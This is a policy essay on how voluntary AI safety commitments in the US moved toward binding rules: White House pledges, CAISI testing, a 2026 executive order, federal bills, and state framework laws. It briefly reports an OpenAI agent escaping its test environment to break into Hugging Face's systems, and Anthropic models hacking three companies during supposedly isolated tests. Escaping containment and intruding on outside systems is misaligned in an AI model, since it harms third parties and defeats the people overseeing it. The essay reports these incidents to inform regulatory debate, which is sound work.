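On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have their own staff and outside experts test new models before release for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. Each company chose its own testers and could release a model whatever the testers found. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, so the scheme allowed from the start for binding rules to replace it. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024.

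*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of them scored zero.

Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what they had disclosed. A company that tested thoroughly and published nothing would have scored poorly, and companies have good security reasons not to disclose how they protect model weights. The scores therefore measure how far an outsider could verify the companies' promises, which a legislator would also need to know before relying on those promises.

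In October 2023, three months after the voluntary promises, President Biden issued an executive order that made part of the practice compulsory. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He could end the reporting requirement alone because Congress had never enacted it.

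### Agreements with a federal tester

The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute could tell a developer what it had found but could not delay a release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and continued the testing. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

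These agreements brought in a tester that the companies did not employ, but gave it no more power than anyone had under the 2023 promises. CAISI was also small. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts its budget at $15 million a year. A draft bill that she and Rep. Jay Obernolte released in June would have raised this to $100 million and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. It would also have established CAISI by statute, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

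By then the administration had become much more interested in testing. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented skill at cyberattacks. For months before that, Trump officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to override state safety laws.

In May, Kevin Hassett suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". The government could not then require this. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, but CAISI could test models only when companies invited it to. The order that the White House was drafting also ruled out mandatory licensing.

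### Executive Order 14409

The order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies as a "covered frontier model" under the NSA's classified cyber benchmark. If it does, the 30-day review comes before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The government's review may therefore end well before the public can use the model.

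A model can't pass or fail this review. The order doesn't oblige the government to report its findings by the thirtieth day, and a developer that learns of a serious danger may release the model anyway. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model for review. CAISI has no formal role, although the director of NIST, its parent agency, helps advise the agencies that design the review.

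The order's 30-day limit, down from 90 days in the May draft, is half the initial period in the 1938 drug law. The order also gives testers no way to restart the period, as Frances Kelsey did to get more time to examine thalidomide, so testers who run out of time have to rely on the developer to wait.

Opinions differed on what the order would lead to. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did "almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought such open-ended orders could give officials more ways to control AI development. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point". Two law firms told their clients to take the order seriously. Ropes & Gray's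 *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described it as "voluntary in form" but pointed to the institutions it was creating. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues thought the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

In June the government used another means of putting pressure on a developer when it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted them around the end of the month. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the end of a standoff that affected AI politics in Washington and abroad.

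Under export law, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. Giving a foreign citizen access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. An AI company usually offers the same model online to customers in many countries and employs engineers from several of them, so a licence requirement can disrupt a launch almost as much as refusing approval would.

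Critics, including the Cato Institute, argued that the action made a voluntary regime compulsory in practice without a statute. A developer that has seen the government restrict a competitor's model has a strong reason to cooperate with a review, even if no law requires it. This resembles the background threat in the economists' models, but the threat is more credible here because the administration is using powers it already has and doesn't need to win a vote.

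The government has a reasonable legal argument. Congress gave it these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and one of their main purposes is to protect national security. Controlling a model that is very good at breaking into computer systems plausibly serves that purpose. The June order does not block the use of these powers, because its clause against mandatory licensing covers only the section that sets up the voluntary review, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers.

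But Congress designed export controls to govern what leaves the country, and officials who use them to decide when a model may launch are using them for a different purpose. Companies also have less protection than they would under a typical approval law. Britain's Medicines Act entitled a drug company to written reasons and a hearing, whereas Congress exempted export decisions from most of the usual rules on agency procedure and court review. Sacks had feared that voluntary review would turn into licensing without a new law. Something close to that happened within weeks of the order, although through export law rather than the review itself.

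### How reviews work now

The agencies developed the voluntary framework mostly in private. Lau and colleagues cite press reports that the White House was in "advanced talks" with developers at the start of July and had sent them draft standards by July 27. The White House had not published the draft by the end of the month. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders cannot check which models qualify or how hard the tests are.

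Accounts from late 2026 disagree about how voluntary the system is. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (Tam) describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and industry-led, with a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, says that a bill requiring government approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does.

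Both descriptions can be accurate. No rule requires a company to submit a model, but it may still decide that releasing one against the government's wishes is too risky. If so, the government has gained much of the power of approval regulation without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that usually come with it. Unlike a statute, this arrangement would also depend on who is president.

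### The September accord

The September accord calls for internal safety controls, outside auditors and oversight by each company's board. Under the accord, a company hires someone to examine its model, whereas under the June order a government agency examines it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump signed the accord with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and that he has encouraged "self-policing".

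The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the agency most likely to be able to enforce such a promise. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a company's broken public promise about privacy as deception. In 2012, for example, Facebook settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy and accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019, after concluding that Facebook had violated the order, the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty.

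The accord would be a difficult case for the FTC, which would have to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them. The accord's repeated "should" reads more like a recommendation than a claim about what a company does. A false statement that independent auditors had checked a particular model would be much easier to act against. Even then, the FTC would usually act only after the breach, and a first case often ends in an order about future conduct. The FTC could not stop a company from openly withdrawing its promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

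Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has turned the signatories' end-of-year target for hiring auditors into a December 31 deadline for frontier developers. The deadline makes one part of the accord easy to check, as the European carmakers' numerical target did for their pledge. But a company can meet it by signing a contract, before an auditor has examined anything. The public will learn little about the quality of the audits unless companies also publish what the auditors are allowed to see and what they find.

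### Five proposals for a law

By early December, there were four bills and a draft from Anthropic that would make testing compulsory in different ways. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to the Targeted News Service. The fourth bill is Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act. Anthropic has circulated its draft in Congress.

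| Proposal | Who tests or audits | When the government can stop a model | Voluntary practice it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations that the government licenses | When it poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Company safety frameworks and outside audits |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, by withholding approval | Current pre-release review |
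| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | When it seems unacceptably dangerous | CAISI and its testing |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | During review, unless the government misses its deadline | NSA's role and the 30-day review |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | When it poses a foreseeable, imminent risk above a set level of harm | Company safety plans and outside evaluation |

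The American AI Security Act is closest to the June order. It would make the 30-day review compulsory and let the government extend it by another 30 days if needed. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would also check whether models could help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, and that developers would have to resubmit a model after substantial changes. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government review.

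The SAFE AI Act would do the most to strengthen CAISI, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

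These powers go far beyond CAISI's voluntary testing, and with a $15 million budget, it could hardly use them without many more staff. The draft seems to allow time for hiring, since most of its measures would begin 18 months after enactment, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model almost immediately.

MONITOR is the clearest case of approval regulation, because it would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without a licence. It would make the present review a legal requirement, but independent organisations would do the testing. Of the five proposals, it is closest to the final stage of Hassabis's plan. A developer that produced too little evidence would presumably have to wait, as a drug company must.

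FRONTIER relies more on disclosure. Under the July text, any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly independent audit, according to the essay *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it created an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

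Outside such an emergency, the developer would decide when to release a model. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticised the July bill for this. It also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, although the market of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to develop. Trahan's revision addressed much of the second objection by overriding only weaker state laws. But Hashim and colleagues note that the revised bill still contains no binding federal safety standards.

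The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft uses a similar threshold. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if harm on this scale was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

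Laboratories could pay these evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. This condition would prevent a laboratory from paying more for a favorable result, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to please the laboratory. An Anthropic spokesperson described the proposals as "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now, and that passing it could forestall a stronger law. His argument is plausible given the June export controls. The government can already obstruct a release on broad national security grounds, and a statute listing the permitted grounds might narrow its options. A narrower power would benefit Anthropic, which had been the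 target of those controls, and would give every developer clearer rules.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that on November 30 Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require risk assessments before training and embedded independent evaluators, and would let the government block models that fail safety tests. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had already adopted many of these measures. If Congress required them, Anthropic would have less to change than some rivals.

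### What drove the change

In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to require developers of the most powerful AI systems to submit them to the Energy Department for testing before sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Congress did not pass the bill, but the government was already testing models under voluntary agreements.

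Those agreements had existed for about 20 months when Anthropic announced Mythos. During those months the federal government moved away from binding rules, as Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement and his officials attacked state laws. The Mythos announcement therefore explains the timing of the May agreements and the June order better than CAISI's earlier work does. It also came before the summer's security incidents and the elections. Voluntary action still played some part, since Anthropic chose to tell the public what its model could do.

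An OpenAI agent escaped its closed test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI accepted responsibility on July 21. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests the company had thought were closed off from the internet.

These events can't have been the origin of the FRONTIER Act. The July text is dated July 22, a day after OpenAI's statement, and the bill grew out of a draft that Trahan and Obernolte had released in June. The events might have influenced its final wording, and they clearly influenced what came later. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups cited the summer's incidents and argued that voluntary transparency would fall short without binding federal standards. That same week, Stan (2026) reported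 in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block releases. Rep. Sara Jacobs also referred to models that "break out of test environments" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The incidents also exposed a weakness in pre-release review. They happened during testing, when OpenAI was using an internal prototype alongside another model, so a review shortly before release could have come too late. The SAFE AI Act addresses this problem with tests before internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, addresses it less well. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep.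 Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the Hugging Face breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. An exit poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their congressional vote, according to Crowell & Moring. That figure combines worries about electricity bills and land with worries about dangerous models, so it is weak evidence that voters wanted pre-release testing.

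The elections had their clearest effect on preemption. The Trahan and Obernolte draft in June, the July FRONTIER Act and the September Senate draft would all have overridden some state AI laws, but none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws. Safety groups had asked for this before the elections, but Democrats gained the votes to insist on it only afterwards. The change may reduce Republican support. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's revision. The elections did not produce the plan for compulsory NSA review, which Gottheimer had already announced on September 18 as part of the American AI Security Act.

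Too much happened between April and December to measure the effect of each cause separately, but the sequence suggests that Mythos and then the incidents created most of the pressure for binding rules, while the elections shifted the terms in favour of the states. Voluntary testing mainly supplied institutions and procedures that some of the bills would reuse. The companies' failure to contain their models seems to have strengthened the case for a law more than any successful test did.

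### The votes needed for a law

Congress had passed none of these bills by December 4. Trump remains the largest obstacle. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need at least four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably reach 60. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. He thinks an override would be hard at present unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use. He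 also suggests other routes, such as attaching AI provisions to must-pass bills.

Some sponsors had hoped to move sooner. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte wanted a combined AI package ready for a House vote in December, and Lieu said in November that the outgoing Congress could still pass his shutdown bill. Bills not enacted before that Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If the new Congress enacted the SAFE AI Act in June 2027 with its current timetable, most of the act's requirements would not apply until December 2028.

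## Company safety frameworks written into law

Since 2023 AI developers have voluntarily published safety frameworks, documents in which a company says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union combines binding duties with a voluntary code that describes how companies can meet them. Government testing of AI models, by contrast, was still voluntary in December 2026.

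### Responsible scaling policies and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first of these documents in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy, a term developed with the testing group now called METR. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

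Anthropic wanted this kind of risk governance to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". At the Bletchley Park AI summit in November 2023, Dario Amodei said such policies were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. He did not want legislators to copy Anthropic's policy word for word. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

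Later that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and to say what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own limits, nobody could penalise a breach, and several signatories had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened.

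### California's veto and its second attempt

In 2024 California's legislature tried to go further than the companies had. It passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments and later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He then asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

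A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a milder successor to the vetoed bill. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

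The framework must cover ten topics, including dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from the company's internal use of its models. Companies must publish a report with each new model, notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

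PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original voluntary policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The nearest clause in SB 53 instead requires a framework to describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy".

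Anthropic's clause specified what had to happen if the safeguards were not ready. The statute requires a company to describe its review, but leaves the decision to the company. The law makes a promise to pause enforceable if the company's framework includes one, but doesn't require the company to make that promise.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act started out stricter too. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 barred a developer from releasing a model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They removed the ban on risky releases. They also cut the maximum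 penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept some stronger provisions. The amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

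Illinois added independent audits with SB 315, which passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, and which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework from January 1, 2028, and to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the company cannot make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

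Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that the trade group TechNet objected to the audits, arguing that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. The act reduces this difficulty by limiting what auditors must decide. They check whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, and assess its internal controls, but they don't have to decide whether the framework would keep the public safe.

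### Europe's voluntary code and binding duties

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties that apply regardless of what a company has promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

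The act sets out these duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a code of practice on how to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to writing a framework, defining unacceptable levels of risk, and proceeding with a model only if its risks are acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the act. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

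A practice can therefore stay formally voluntary even though the duty it fulfills is binding. Under the US nuclear regulator's training rule, the industry's own accreditation similarly counts as one means of compliance. Both arrangements let a government use an industry's methods while keeping the power to judge the results.

### Who sets the standard, and who can change it

A duty to follow a published framework is different from a duty to meet a safety level set by a government. The EU's 2009 regulation on car emissions set a target for each manufacturer. If it had instead required manufacturers to publish and meet their own targets, a company about to miss its target could have raised it. A developer under SB 53 is in much the same position, because it can change its legal duty by rewriting its framework.

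| Law or code | Framework duty begins | Rule on revisions | Limit on weakening the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No minimum safety level |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No minimum safety level; state office can add reporting rules |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2028 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | No minimum safety level; auditors check compliance |
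| EU code of practice | August 2025, for signatories | Send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days and record the reasons | Framework must remain state of the art; the AI Act's duties still apply |

The three state laws give a company 30 days after changing its framework to disclose the change, so it could apparently weaken the framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change a few weeks later. The report that accompanies each new model would give some warning, since it must summarise the company's risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework.

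Penalties for breaking a framework may also encourage companies to promise less, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to a precise threshold. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, so the fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity probably matters more than the fine.

There are still good reasons to let companies write the standard. Tests and safeguards change quickly, and legislatures have no settled science for deciding what level of capability is safe. Publication also lets people compare frameworks and notice when one becomes weaker. The EU's code keeps some of this flexibility by letting companies propose their own thresholds, but the Commission can reject them as inadequate. The US state agencies have no equivalent power.

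Some federal proposals would close part of this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for frameworks and decide which changes count as material, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Licensed outside organisations would also assess whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

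Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026 is a test of these rules because it came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. Version 3.0 removed the company's promise to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards and replaced it with a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with external review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on how its commitments relate to what competitors do.

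Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for narrowing its safety policy pledge, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also said that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

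Critics saw Anthropic as abandoning its most important promise once it became hard to keep. A pledge to pause is useful only if it holds while rivals keep going, since a company under no competitive pressure gives up little by waiting. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, but it also means the pledge never bound the company as many readers had assumed.

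Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy would have met California's rule on changes, because the company published the new text and its reasons on the same day. But the rule may not have applied to that policy. Anthropic had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and it still called the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" when it announced version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). California therefore probably could not have enforced the pledge to pause, even while the policy contained it. However, the attorney general might have argued that the policy was also a framework under SB 53, because the law's definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

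A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document and put only what the law requires in the legal one. The ban on false statements still gives the state some control over the voluntary document, because it covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the ban, a company could openly withdraw a pledge but not secretly ignore it.

The EU's rules would have constrained the change more. Anthropic could delete its pledge under those rules too, but it would still have to reduce systemic risks to a level it could defend to the Commission. Anthropic's argument about competitors also supports legislation, because a rule that made every developer pause under the same conditions would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. None of the three state laws contains such a rule.

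### Did the frameworks cause the laws?

There is unusually direct evidence that voluntary frameworks shaped these laws. California's legislators found in SB 53 that major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient, so they concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding. This fits Wildeford's account of how voluntary practices become law.

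It is harder to show that the frameworks made a law more likely. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, when only a few companies had published a framework, so it was willing to regulate without an established industry practice to copy. The governor vetoed that bill. SB 53, the 2025 bill based on the frameworks, required little that leading companies had not already promised, which probably made it easier for him to sign. Other things had also changed since the veto, including the release of his experts' report. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an analysis of SB 53, lists three advocacy groups and no AI companies as the bill's sources.

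Some AI companies also supported these laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill, although OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Legislators amended the Illinois bill partly to meet Anthropic's concerns. Its sponsors modelled it on the California and New York laws and hoped it would help create a national standard. The companies may have wanted to bind their rivals, but they may also have sincerely wanted common rules.

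The frameworks may also have limited how strict the laws became. The California and New York legislatures both passed bans on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The governors' interventions removed both bans, but the duty for companies to follow their own frameworks survived. This outcome fits the survey experiments in which voluntary action reduced support for stricter laws. But Newsom did not cite voluntary frameworks as his reason for vetoing the California bill, and intense industry opposition alone could explain why both bans were removed.

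The frameworks came too late to have caused the EU's AI Act, though GovAI calls them a foundation for it as well as for the laws in California and New York. The European Commission proposed the act in 2021, and negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, less than three months after Anthropic published the first framework. The frameworks' influence is much clearer in the code of practice, which experts drafted in 2024 and 2025, when they could draw on several companies' frameworks.

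Even so, the US laws turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty quickly. California took two years, compared with 31 years for the FDA's certification of food colours. This was possible partly because the duty California chose required no government test, no large new agency and no agreement on how safe a model must be.

### Federal preemption

Congress or the courts could still undo these state laws. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Opponents of state regulation have tried several ways to get state laws preempted, so far mostly without a federal statute.

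In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The moratorium would have threatened those laws without creating any federal safety duty to replace them. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months later.

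President Trump then tried executive action. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado had replaced its act in May with a weaker one based on notices, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Colorado legislators had delayed the original act the year before, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

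Supporters of preemption have a reasonable case against 50 different sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA president Matt Schruers said at a debate on December 1, 2026 that inconsistent requirements are especially costly for smaller businesses. This argument is weaker for frontier safety, because the three state laws cover only very large companies and share most of their definitions. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed these laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism".

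A federal law that overrides state laws could also extend the safety framework requirement to the whole country. The House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's requirements largely mirrored those in the state laws, but states could not have added stronger ones during that period. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce his bill requiring companies to publish safety protocols, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

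The National Governors Association also asked Congress in November to preserve states' authority. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would largely preserve that authority by overriding only weaker state laws, but someone would have to decide which laws are weaker. If the federal act set stricter requirements for frameworks but exempted some companies that Illinois requires to hire auditors, each law would be stronger in one respect, and a court might have to settle whether the Illinois audits could continue.

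## How far the drug precedent fits AI

California, New York and Illinois let each AI developer write the safety standard that it must then follow. Drug companies have no such freedom, and some people want AI companies to lose theirs. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's, as Shibu (2026) reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI*. Hinton said that convincing the FDA that a drug is safe takes great effort and about a billion dollars. He thinks AI should face at least that much scrutiny, according to Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" for Artificial Intelligence: Is It a Workable Idea?*

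In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote *Reputation and Power*, argue that under approval regulation, compulsory tests and the regulator's veto strengthen each other. Firms test more because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers, and the regulator can insist on good methods because it can reject results from bad ones. Drug companies also have a reason to behave well because they earn most from their newest products and so will need the FDA's approval again. AI developers would probably have the same incentive, since they replace their models often.

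For drug-style approval to work, the regulator must be able to define the product, measure its risks, observe what companies do and enforce a ban on unapproved products. Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI fits all four assumptions poorly, though they thought better tests and institutions might change that.

### Defining the product

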